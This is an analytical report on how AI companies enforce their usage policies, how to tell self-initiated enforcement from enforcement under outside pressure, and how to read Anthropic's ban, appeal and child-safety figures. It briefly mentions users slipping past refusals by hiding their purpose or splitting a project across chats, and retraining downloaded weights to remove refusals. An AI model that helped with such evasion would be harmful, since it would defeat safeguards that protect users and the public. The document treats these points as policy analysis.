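# Do AI Companies Enforce Their Own Usage Policies Without Outside Pressure?

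## What usage policies say and how companies enforce them

A usage policy is the set of rules that an AI company publishes on what customers and users may do with its product. Some companies call it an acceptable use policy. OpenAI publishes one for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, Google for Gemini and xAI for Grok. Each company watches for violations of its own policy and decides how to respond. An enforcement action is anything it does in response, such as blocking an answer, warning a user, suspending or banning an account, cancelling a contract or reporting someone to the police. Outsiders see little of this, so they have reason to ask whether a company acts on violations it finds itself or mostly on those that journalists, researchers, regulators and courts bring to its attention.

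### What the rules forbid, and to whom they apply

Usage policies bind people by contract. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Developers put the restrictions either in the terms of service that users accept or in the copyright licence that comes with a model. Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six policies explicitly banned disinformation, 26 banned harassment and 21 banned child sexual abuse material, but only seven mentioned weapons. A general ban on illegal activity may still cover uses that a policy doesn't name, so the low counts overstate the gaps. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires developers to disclose their usage policies but, as Klyman points out, not to enforce them. Chinese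 rules from 2023 went further and required providers to warn, restrict or suspend users who engaged in illegal activity.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its models: people using the Claude app, developers, businesses that access Claude through a cloud provider, and end users of other companies' products that incorporate Claude. These end users may not know they are using it.

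OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective 20 November 2026, prohibit use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". Anthropic forbids tracking a person's location, communications or associations without consent, and names facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. xAI's rules, published as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), prohibit "undressing or nudifying real persons". Some of these clauses are easier to apply than others. A filter can catch a nudified photograph because the image appears in the output. But a chat doesn't show whether the people in a spreadsheet of phone locations agreed to be tracked, and the company may have no way to find out.

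The published policy also does not always govern what a customer may do. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions in contracts with government customers, and OpenAI grants specific partners case-by-case exceptions. In a policy essay also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman points out that the company and its client know which uses the contract allows, while regulators and the public may assume that the public policy applies. An apparent violation by a large customer that goes unpunished may therefore be a use that the company has privately approved.

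Companies revise these rules often, and Anthropic does so every year. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), announced on 8 October and effective 12 November, cites new model capabilities, customer feedback and misuse the company had observed, such as state media outlets running networks of fake accounts. Most of the changes clarified existing rules, but one added a new kind of rule, a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the company meant only extreme cases with no discernible purpose, and exempted ordinary frustration, dark fiction and model testing. The main sanction is mild. Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) reports that Claude ends the conversation and that the rule does not explicitly mention bans. However,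 Anthropic may suspend or terminate access for any violation of the policy, and nothing in the policy exempts this rule.

A user who spent December 2026 insulting Claude broke a rule that was not yet in force in September, so anyone judging an old case needs the version of the policy that applied at the time.

### From a refusal to a police report

The enforcement clauses allow companies to act on violations but rarely require them to. Anthropic "may warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access", and repeated violations of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* "may lead to restrictions". None of the policies lists the cost of these steps, but how they work makes it fairly clear that the cost per case rises steeply from a warning to termination.

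Enforcement starts with the model refusing requests. Developers remove some prohibited material from the training data, then train the model on human ratings of its answers so that it refuses requests that would break the policy. Klyman calls the rules for the model's own conduct a model behaviour policy and separates them from the usage policy because they are broader. For example, a developer may train a model to be polite without forbidding users to write rude text. Refusals need no staff and cost almost nothing per message. But the model generally has only the conversation to go on, so a user who lies about their purpose, or spreads a harmful project over several innocent-looking chats, may get through. Models also refuse some harmless requests from honest users, so a refusal is poor evidence of wrongdoing. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

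A classifier is a separate program that scores prompts or outputs for signs of prohibited content. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated systems that scan developers' use of Gemini for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Classifiers let a company look across many messages and accounts, which a model cannot do when it refuses a request. Every scan uses computing power, and some scans raise false alarms, which become more common as the classifier is made more sensitive.

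Hash-matching, which is narrower, reduces an uploaded image to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with a list of fingerprints from known child abuse images. It takes little computing power and rarely flags the wrong image, but it misses any image that nobody has yet added to the list. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 15,079 child-safety reports that the company filed from January to June 2026, of which 12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. So about five reports in six concerned images that someone had already identified elsewhere.

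**Human review.** Google staff manually review projects on its developer platform that repeatedly show suspicious activity. Reviewers can weigh context and try to tell a novelist from a stalker. But they are expensive, and they read what users thought was private. Klyman warns that close monitoring of users could itself lead to privacy violations. No company could afford to have people read everything, so reviewers see only what software or a complaint has flagged. Once an employee has reviewed a case, the company can no longer claim it didn't know about it.

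**Warnings and limits.** Google notifies users of confirmed violations in the product or by email. Anthropic may temporarily apply stricter safety filters to repeat violators, a step between a warning and a ban. For developers and businesses, Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* bases warnings on thresholds for violations across the customer's whole account. These measures cost the company little because the customer keeps paying. They work better on careless users than on determined ones, who learn from a warning to hide their violations better.

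**Suspensions and bans.** Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That total includes bans for misuse, for signing up from unsupported countries, and for breaking other terms. Banning a spammer's new free account costs the company no revenue, but banning a business can hurt both sides. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* describes how 60 employees of Belo lost access at once, after an email that cited the usage policy without naming the rule or the conduct. Some banned users probably return under another account, since Anthropic has a separate clause against doing so.

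**Appeals.** OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let users appeal enforcement decisions. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, a little over one for every ten appeals. Each serious appeal takes a reviewer's time. Appeals can only correct wrongful enforcement, because nobody appeals a violation that the company missed. Companies disclose little about how they decide appeals.

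**Referral to the authorities.** OpenAI, SpaceXSI and Anthropic all report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. None of their usage policies makes a similar promise about other crimes, such as a shooting that a user appears to be planning. In those cases the company has to judge from a chat log whether the user is serious, and a mistake could expose an innocent person to the police or result in deaths.

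### Other firms' products and downloadable weights

All of these steps assume a hosted model, one that runs on servers the developer controls or can monitor, and a user the developer can identify. The second assumption largely fails when another business builds a product on the model, because requests arrive under that business's account and the business, not the developer, knows who its users are. If one of them breaks the rules, the developer can cut off the whole business, including its innocent users, or leave the business to deal with the offender.

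Anthropic relies on its customers to help enforce its usage policies. Anthropic's *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API* says that the company's safety features "are not failsafe" and describes committed partners as "a second line of defense". The company's *API Safeguards Tools* recommends that businesses set up human review and restrict or remove users with high violation rates. It also advises customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock to keep prompts and answers in their own private storage for evaluation. A business that ignores this advice may have no record to examine when something goes wrong.

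OpenAI used to review applications built on its models before they launched. Its changelog shows that developers needed approval for their applications until October 2022 and had to register them until November 2022, when OpenAI switched to automated and manual monitoring for violations. The change made it far easier to build on the models, and it meant that OpenAI's first chance to catch a bad application came after launch. The 2026 revision again requires prior approval for platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but not for ordinary applications that use a model.

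Developers have almost no control over how people use a model once its weights can be downloaded. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computer. The developer doesn't receive the prompts, so it can't scan them or close the accounts of people who break the rules. Users can also retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey released the weights of their main models, including Meta, whose Llama 2 licence covered more than 3,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Some licences also apply to models that others derive from the original, as Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does.

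To enforce such a licence, the developer must first learn of the violation, usually from someone else, and then take legal action against the violator. Klyman noted in 2024 that the use restrictions in one common family of licences had never been legally tested, and that few people would be paid to enforce them. The restrictions may still do some good, since most companies are not bad actors and will follow a clear rule even if nobody polices it. But it is close to impossible for the developer to find and stop a violation by itself. It would therefore be unfair to hold Meta's record on Llama to the standard of OpenAI's on ChatGPT, although Meta chose to release the weights.

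### Promises about the company's own conduct

Usage policies set rules for customers. AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which are promises about how the companies will develop and release powerful models. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, under which the company assesses its most advanced models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, sabotage by the AI and loss of human control.

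If a customer uses Claude to write ransomware, that breaks the usage policy, and Anthropic can ban the customer. If Anthropic released a model without the assessment its safety framework calls for, the company itself would be the violator. Some laws now hold companies to the frameworks they publish. Where no such law applies, the company has to enforce the framework on itself, which means delaying a product. The two documents are easy to confuse because a filter against bioweapons requests can help implement both, but millions of banned accounts are not evidence that a company would hold back a model of its own.

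## How to tell unprompted enforcement from enforcement under pressure

An enforcement action is unprompted if the company found the violation itself and acted before any outsider raised it. It is prompted if the company acted after an outsider raised the violation, without a legal order, and compelled if a law, regulator or court required the action. Outside pressure means exposure, demands or sanctions from outsiders such as journalists, researchers, regulators, courts, business partners and large customers. A company may fear losing a business partner or large customer more than it fears pressure from the others.

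Ordinary users are outsiders too, so a ban that follows a user's complaint counts as prompted. But a complaint sent through the company's own reporting form puts far less pressure on the company than a newspaper story does, so it helps to record which kind of outsider raised the case.

### Classing a case

To class an action, one needs to find out:

1. who found the violation
2. when the company first knew about it
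3. when an outsider first raised it
4. when the company acted
5. how widely the fix applied
6. whether the fix lasted

An action is compelled if a law or an order required it, regardless of who found the violation. Otherwise, its class depends on whether the company acted before or after outside pressure began. If a company finds a violation, does nothing, and bans the user after a journalist calls, the ban is prompted, even though the company knew about the violation before the journalist did. How widely a fix applies and how long it lasts don't affect the class, but they help show whether the company fixed the problem or made a token change. One case can include actions in different classes, such as an unprompted ban followed months later by a prompted report to the police.

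*Reddit and the Fourth Estate* (Habib and Nithyanand, 2021) describes r/jailbait, a forum for provocative pictures of minors. Reddit knew about it by 2008, when the forum won the site's award for best forum of the year. Reddit banned it in October 2011, the month after Anderson Cooper attacked it on CNN, so this was enforcement under pressure. The ban was also narrow, since Reddit took no action against similar forums such as r/asianjailbait. For most of the three years before the ban, Reddit had no rule against such pictures, so the delay was not three years of failing to enforce its policies.

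In AI cases, such as Grok's sexualised images of real people or OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, the date the company first knew about the problem is initially in its own records. Outsiders learn it only if somebody discloses it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to sort their decisions in a similar way. A platform that restricts content must log whether it acted on its own initiative, on an ordinary notice, or on a notice from a trusted flagger, an expert body approved by a national regulator. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million of these records from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and TikTok each logged more than 99% of their actions as own-initiative.

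Some of that 99% may still have resulted from outside pressure. If a newspaper exposes a kind of scam and the platform responds by building a classifier for it, every removal the classifier then makes counts as own-initiative, even though outside pressure led the platform to build it. When software enforces a policy in bulk, it makes more sense to classify the decision to start looking as prompted or unprompted than to classify each removal.

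The figures are also unreliable. Platforms report the same actions twice, in a public database and in periodic reports, and for some companies the two differ widely. Snapchat's entries in the database show 0.69 million own-initiative actions and 1.76 million that followed notices, an own-initiative share of 28%. Its reports show 19.79 million and about 3,000, a share of more than 99.9%.

### Response lag

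Response lag is the time between the company's first knowledge of a violation and its action. Suppose a company learns of a violation on 1 March, a journalist asks about it on 1 June, and the company bans the user on 3 June. The response lag is 94 days. The company may prefer to say it acted within two days, which is true counting from the journalist's question, so it is best to record both intervals.

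When software does most of the monitoring, it is unclear when a company should count as knowing about a violation, because a classifier may flag a chat weeks before anybody reads it. Counting from the flag seems harsh, since many flags are false alarms, but counting from human review rewards a company for leaving its flags unread. It is probably fairest to record both dates. When neither is public, outsiders can still work out the latest date by which the company knew. For example, a company that received a written complaint on 10 May knew by that day, and may have known earlier.

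Some published figures come close to this measure. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records more than 172,000 notices it sent to platforms about abusive or exploitative material. Platforms removed the images and videos an average of 2.6 days later. All of those removals were prompted by a notice, and the true lag was longer wherever a platform already knew about the material before the notice arrived.

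Other figures measure how long material stays online, which includes any time before the platform discovers it. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) used the EU database to study five platforms over a year and found that some illegal content stayed up for weeks or months. In its simulations, removal within hours significantly reduced the number of people exposed, but removal after delays as long as the real ones did not curb the spread.

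A short average lag can also be a bad sign. The average leaves out violations that a company never notices, so a company that looks only for the easiest cases may appear very quick.

### Acting early for fear of exposure

A company may enforce a rule before anyone complains because it expects a complaint soon. This enforcement looks unprompted from the dates, and the company did find the violation itself, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if it expected no outside scrutiny.

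In July 2022 Google announced that apps in its Play Store needed robust systems for removing violent threats and some kinds of misinformation. Gettr and Truth Social, two social networks that promised free speech, risked losing access to the store. Gab, a similar network, was already shut out, so it did not face this risk. In *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*, McRae (2025) compared 28 million posts by 62,000 users of the three networks. After the announcement, threatening posts on Gettr and Truth Social fell relative to Gab, and they fell most among users who had previously posted the most threats. The fall was 40 to 60% of the previous average for each standard deviation in a user's earlier threat level, and it lasted until the study ended in December 2024.

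Google removed none of these apps over the new rule, and McRae knows of no press coverage of it. An outsider logging the dates would have classified the extra post removals as unprompted, even though a powerful business partner had required them as a condition of access. McRae infers the stricter moderation from missing posts and did not observe the platforms' decisions, but tests for self-censorship by users found no sign of it.

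Reddit's reasons for acting are harder to determine. Habib and Nithyanand studied 120 forums that Reddit banned or quarantined for toxic content between 2015 and April 2020. Only 43 had received bad press beforehand, but the other 77 cases weren't necessarily unprompted. When the statistical model included both press criticism and complaints from other Reddit users, a forum's toxicity no longer had a significant effect of its own on whether Reddit acted. Equally toxic forums that Reddit left alone had faced about a third as much media pressure.

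This doesn't prove that Reddit ignored toxicity until somebody complained. The study measured toxicity with software that scores individual posts. The numbers could look the same if journalists and Reddit's staff were both reacting to something the software missed, such as organised harassment. The study does describe Reddit as having to choose between banning a forum early, which would anger its users, and waiting, which would risk the kind of press that drives away advertisers. A company that weighs the options this way will sometimes act before any bad press appears, but still in order to avoid it.

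One way to detect such anticipation is to see what happens when the pressure ends. If Google dropped its rule and threats reappeared on Truth Social, that would suggest the network had been enforcing Google's standards rather than its own.

### Voluntary rules with a law behind them

Some enforcement that looks voluntary is partly required by law. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) obliges online services to report apparent child abuse material to NCMEC "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it, but does not require them to monitor users or scan for such material. Anthropic's child-safety reports therefore result from a voluntary decision to scan and a legal duty to report any apparent abuse material the company found.

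This creates a bad incentive, because a service that doesn't look for abuse files may never gain the knowledge that triggers the duty to report them. According to NCMEC, more than 2,000 companies had registered to send reports by the end of 2025, and 78 had access to its list of 12.1 million fingerprints of known abuse files. Many of the others may host few images, but the reporting law wouldn't require them to use the list even if they hosted millions.

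New laws can also change the number of reports. In May 2024 the U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the reporting duty to the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, and raised the maximum fine for a first knowing failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for the largest services and $600,000 for others. In 2025 enticement reports rose by 158% and trafficking reports by 323%. NCMEC attributes the increases partly to the new law, and it seems very unlikely that trafficking itself more than quadrupled in a year. So a company that reported far more trafficking in 2025 than in 2024 had not necessarily become more conscientious.

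AI companies' rules overlap with the law. Of the 127 restrictions that Klyman counted in usage policies, more than 40 concern content that may be illegal, such as fraud, malware and defamation, and Klyman thinks developers ban it partly to reduce their own liability. Enforcement records can hide this overlap. Trujillo and colleagues report that LinkedIn and Pinterest log content that breaks both the law and their own rules as a breach of their own rules, while X says it takes no action on its own initiative on the grounds that content is illegal. A ban that cites only the usage policy may therefore still be partly a response to legal risk.

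Enforcement of rules against lawful conduct is better evidence of what a company will do voluntarily. Nine of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey banned political uses such as campaigning and lobbying, most of which are legal. A developer that finds and stops a paying campaign consultant is probably not acting out of fear of prosecution.

### How visible cases can rank companies backwards

Counting the public cases can give the wrong answer even if each is classified correctly, because companies and their critics choose what to publish. A company may keep quiet about violations to avoid embarrassment or teaching others how to get past its filters. It may also publicise a few as advertising.

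Outsiders are also selective. Habib and Nithyanand found that toxicity drew more press criticism when a forum was popular. The same is probably true of companies, so much of the misconduct at an obscure one may go unexposed. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, the media and industry regulators played a large part in exposing the frauds, and journalists could improve their reputations mainly by covering the big cases.

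In a simplified hypothetical example, Companies A and B each have 1,000 violations, and each acts on every violation that it finds or that outsiders expose.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations the company finds | 900 | 100 |
| Finds it publicises | 9 | 50 |
| Violations it misses | 100 | 900 |
| Misses that outsiders expose | 20 | 10 |
| Visible cases | 29 | 60 |
| Share of visible cases that look unprompted | 31% | 83% |
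| Share of all violations the company finds | 90% | 10% |

Company A is by far the better enforcer, and anyone who goes by the visible cases will conclude the opposite.

The size of the error depends on two numbers. Let *p* be the share of its finds that a company publicises, and *e* the share of its misses that outsiders expose. Then:

visible odds = true odds × (*p* ÷ *e*)

Company A's true ratio of unprompted to prompted cases is 9 to 1, but it publicises 1% of its finds while outsiders expose 20% of its misses. Multiplying 9 by 1%/20% gives a visible ratio of 0.45 to 1, so 31% of its visible cases are unprompted. Company B's true ratio is only 1 to 9, but it publicises half its finds while outsiders expose about 1.1% of its misses. Multiplying 1/9 by 50%/1.1% gives a visible ratio of about 5 to 1, so 83% of its visible cases are unprompted. The visible share would match the true one if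 a company publicised its finds at the same rate as outsiders exposed its misses, but outsiders generally know neither rate and have no reason to expect them to be equal.

Collecting more cases doesn't help, because ten times as many would give the same 31% and 83% if companies and journalists kept choosing cases in the same way.

Raw report totals can also mislead. NCMEC received 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but the increase is weak evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, none of which contained anything police could act on. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), citing Bloomberg, explains that Amazon had scanned its models' training data and found matches with known abuse images. The 2025 total therefore reflects the extent of Amazon's search more than what anyone did with its products.

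### Evidence that avoids the selection problem

A random sample solves the problem because neither the company nor its critics choose the cases. In the example, an auditor who drew 100 violations at random from each company would expect A to have caught about 90 and B about 10. But nobody has a complete list of violations to draw from, so outside testers often send forbidden requests themselves and count how many get through.

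Internal documents can reveal when a company first knew of a violation and why it acted. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) describes how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube moderated content, using interviews, archived material and internal documents. A message in which a manager orders a ban because a newspaper has called would show that the company acted under pressure, even if the public dates leave that unclear. But leakers tend to pick the most damaging documents and companies tend to release the most flattering, so a court order for every message on a subject provides better evidence than leaks or company releases.

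Researchers can also learn a great deal from a change in outside pressure that is unrelated to the number of violations. The best example is the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001, which brought its former clients under suspicion from new auditors, journalists and investors. These clients made up about a fifth of large American public companies. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared them with other companies, counting frauds that had begun before the scandal broke, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

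Suppose the same share of companies in both groups, *f*, had committed fraud. Ordinary scrutiny catches a fraction *d* of frauds, so the share of companies caught is *f* × *d*. Among Andersen's former clients, intense scrutiny catches a larger fraction, *D*, so the share caught is *f* × *D*. Dividing the first share by the second cancels the unknown *f* and leaves *d* ÷ *D*. Since *D* can't be more than 1, *d* can't be more than this ratio. The best estimate of the ratio was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, so ordinary scrutiny catches at most about a third of frauds.

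The argument fails if Andersen's clients were more dishonest to begin with. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier research that found Andersen no laxer than its rivals, which makes this less likely.

The same method could work for usage policies. If a scandal at one reseller of an AI model led to audits of all the businesses that bought access through it, researchers could compare the violations found there with those found at a similar reseller whose customers weren't audited. They would have to rule out that the scandal happened because the first reseller had worse customers.

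McRae could make this kind of comparison because Google's rule put pressure on Gettr and Truth Social but not on Gab. The 158% increase in enticement reports after the 2024 law is weaker evidence. The law covered every American service at once, so without an exempt group for comparison, we can't tell how much of the increase would have happened anyway.

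## Reading the enforcement figures that companies publish

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of banned accounts, appeals, and reversals. The earliest figures come from Anthropic (2025) and the newest from Anthropic (2026). The last two columns of the table show appeals divided by bans and reversals divided by appeals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
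|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The 2026 total is nearly eight times the previous one and comes to about 63,000 bans a day. Software must be finding most of these accounts, since journalists, researchers and regulators could have reported only a tiny fraction of them. So Anthropic clearly enforces some of its rules unprompted and on a large scale, but it is much less clear which ones.

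### Shifting definitions

When Anthropic reported the 690,000 bans in August 2025, it described them only as enforcement of its usage policy. By January 2026 it also cited its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use Claude. Anthropic may have been counting bans under all three from the start, so it's uncertain whether the earlier totals are comparable with the later ones. The change in wording doesn't explain the jump in 2026, because Anthropic published both the 1.45 million and the 11.4 million figures under the new wording.

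Bans for being in an unsupported region inflate the count, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many there are. Someone who signs up from an unsupported country to fix a spreadsheet has broken a rule, but banning them doesn't show that Anthropic would catch a fraudster in a supported one. A user who keeps returning under new accounts can also add a ban each time. If 10 million of the 2026 bans were for region, the other 1.4 million would be slightly fewer than all the bans of the previous six months, and bans for misuse might not have risen at all.

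Anthropic's child-safety figures have changed too. It reported 421 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. For the first half of 2026 it counted reports instead of pieces of content. It gave a figure of 15,079, and one report may cover several files. Its methods also changed between the two 2025 figures. In August 2025 it mentioned only hash-matching, and by January 2026 it was also using classifiers.

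Still, some of the growth is probably real. Hash-matching alone produced 12,614 reports in the first half of 2026, more than double the 5,005 pieces that all methods found in the previous period. Each report presumably covered at least one file, so the change of unit can't explain the increase. Claude may have had more users, more of them may have uploaded abuse images, or Anthropic may have scanned more uploads, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The published categories also don't account for every report. Besides the hash matches, Anthropic lists 2,018 classifier reports and 193 reports of grooming, trafficking and similar dangers, which leaves 254 of the 15,079 without a category.

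### Why a low reversal rate doesn't show that bans are accurate

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reversed 3.3% of the bans that users appealed. This figure covers only appealed bans, so it doesn't show how accurate bans are in general. It also doesn't show that the other 96.7% of appealed bans were correct, because the company judges its own decisions, and a company could have a reversal rate of zero by rejecting every appeal unread.

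Let *r* be the number of reversals, *a* the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *c* the share of those appeals that the company decides correctly. If it never reverses a ban that was right, then:

wrongful bans = *r* ÷ (*a* × *c*)

If every wrongly banned user appealed and the company corrected every mistake, *a* and *c* are both 1, and there were 1,700 wrongful bans, or 0.12% of the 1.45 million. If only 5% of wrongly banned users appealed and the company accepted a quarter of those appeals, there were 1,700 ÷ (0.05 × 0.25) = 136,000 wrongful bans, or 9.4%. Anthropic's published figures fit both cases equally well.

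An appeal rate of 5% among wrongly banned users is plausible, given that only 3.6% of all banned users appealed. People who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, but someone who loses a free account may switch to another chatbot instead.

The rise to 10.6% in 2026 is also hard to interpret. Stricter filters may have caught more innocent users, or reviewers may have started taking appeals more seriously. Timing may also distort the rate, since Anthropic may decide a June appeal in July.

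Even a true error rate of zero would be weak evidence of good enforcement, because a company can avoid nearly all wrongful bans by banning only the most blatant offenders.

### What the totals leave out

The most important missing number is how many violations Anthropic failed to catch. The 11.4 million bans could cover nearly all the accounts that broke the rules or a small minority of them. The same gap exists across the industry. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops guidance for AI companies, reviewed what 13 providers of foundation models disclose. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* concludes that providers report child abuse material but that the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

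Ban totals also don't show whether a company banned its large customers, because a spammer's free account and a business that pays millions of dollars a year each count as one. A better figure comes from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic estimated in the filing that customers who broke its rules provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It warned investors that tighter restrictions on these customers could slow its growth. Eleven million bans could mean giving up all of that revenue or almost none of it. Tellingly, Anthropic gave this estimate to investors, who could sue if the company misled them, but included nothing like it in its transparency figures.

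The figures may also leave out customers who reach Claude through another company. Anthropic runs hash-matching on its own services and leaves its partners to run their own screening, so its child-safety counts don't measure abuse on the partners' platforms. Klyman found little evidence in 2024 that cloud providers and other distributors were enforcing the policies of the developers whose models they sold. Amazon's cloud business, for example, sold models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy differed substantially from those of the other six. A distributor like this has to run several sets of rules or apply the strictest rule on each subject to everyone.

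Finally, the totals don't show how long the company took to respond or how each case came to light. A user whom a classifier caught within a minute counts the same as one whom a newspaper exposed after a year. Readers can roughly infer that most of Anthropic's bans must have been unprompted, but they can't work out what share were. The company's accounts of individual operations don't fill this gap because, as it notes, the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) "aren't typical misuse".

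### What other companies disclose

Despite these faults, Anthropic's figures are more than readers could have expected a few years ago. The best record of what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the first edition, in 2023, all ten developers disclosed which uses they prohibited. But Klyman reports that only three disclosed how they enforced those prohibitions, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

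By May 2024, ten of 14 developers disclosed some high-level details about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether users received a justification. Some of this improvement came from mild outside pressure. The researchers used only public information for the 2023 edition, but in 2024 they asked each company to submit a report. Companies responded with information they had never published, most of it in three areas, including usage policies.

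In one of the 2024 disclosures, Google stated that it had taken no enforcement actions under its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. It's hard to believe that nobody had broken the policy. Google may have been relying on refusals and filters, acting against offenders under its other rules, or doing very little. Its documentation now describes automated scanning, human review and restrictions on violators, so the 2024 statement may not describe its current practice. But the statement shows that a company can have a detailed policy for a popular product and no record of enforcing it. Klyman suggests that some firms may publish such policies as public relations, which costs them nothing if they don't invest in enforcement.

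Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the newest edition, published in December, reports that the average score fell from 58 to 41 and the share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Scores fell partly because the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several of them stricter, but that doesn't explain the drop in participation. Anthropic prepared its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to gather its information themselves.

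*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has one indicator for the methods a developer uses to enforce its policy and another for enforcement statistics. The researchers dropped the old indicators on justification and appeals, so the Index no longer tracks whether users learn why they lost access.

Only two of the 100 indicators cover enforcement, so a company's total score is a poor guide to how much it reveals about policing its users. Meta's total fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's by 14 and Google's by 6. xAI, scored for the first time, tied for last place with the image company Midjourney, with a score of 14. The researchers didn't score Microsoft.

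Wan and colleagues found only two indicators on which OpenAI disclosed enough and Anthropic didn't: rewards for finding flaws in the model and the retention of user data. Neither concerns enforcement, so in late 2025 Anthropic earned credit on any enforcement indicator where OpenAI did.

Partnership on AI's 2026 review rates the leading companies' progress on reporting incidents and disclosing policy violations as moderate, and the other companies' progress as limited. It rates the leaders' progress on sharing information about how people use their models as significant. Companies seem more willing to publish information about how customers use AI in general than about how customers misuse it.

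Wan and colleagues suggest that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have middling scores because big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If this is right, an index can push companies to disclose about as much as their competitors do, but no more. IBM scored 95, so cost doesn't seem to be what keeps large firms from disclosing more.

### Voluntary reports and European law

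A company that publishes figures voluntarily can redefine them or stop publishing them. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The EU's Digital Services Act limits this discretion. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) follows templates that the European Commission prescribes and covers content moderation, enforcement actions and complaint handling from May to December 2025.

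Anthropic's voluntary totals have no equivalent of the act's split between own-initiative actions and those that followed a notice.

However, the European report covers far less of what Anthropic does, because the law applies to only some features of Claude.ai and Anthropic excludes the others. The company also complains that the format of the templates "is not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". This is plausible, because the legislators were thinking mainly of services where people post things for others to see. Part of the moderation Anthropic reports is blocking web addresses that lead to illegal or prohibited material, a task it shares with the company that supplies Claude's search results. This is very different from dealing with a user who asks Claude for help with a fraud in a private chat.

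Figures required by law aren't guaranteed to be accurate either. Snapchat's two sets of figures, for example, can't be reconciled. Anthropic's voluntary totals cover more of its enforcement but give very little detail, while its mandatory report gives more detail about a small part of it. Adding the two together could count the same ban twice.

### Figures that a useful report would contain

A report that let outsiders judge enforcement would include:

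1. an estimate of all violations, caught and missed, from a random sample of conversations
2. the number of users and conversations, so that readers can turn totals into rates
3. warnings, suspensions, bans and referrals to the police for each rule, with region bans listed separately
4. the share of revenue that comes from customers who broke the rules, and how much of it the company gave up by acting
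5. how each case came to light: the company's own monitoring, a user's complaint, a business partner, a journalist or researcher, or an authority
6. the typical response lag and that of the slowest tenth of cases, counted both from the first automated flag and from the first human review
7. the share of bans that outside reviewers judge to be wrong, from a random sample that includes bans nobody appealed
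8. recalculated figures for earlier periods whenever a definition changes

A company could extract most of these numbers from its own records. The first would take the most new work. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and found 20 violations, five of which the company had already acted on, the estimated violation rate would be 0.2%, and the company would be catching an estimated 25% of violations. The second estimate is very rough because it rests on only 20 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47%. A sample ten times as large would narrow the interval to about 19% to 31%.

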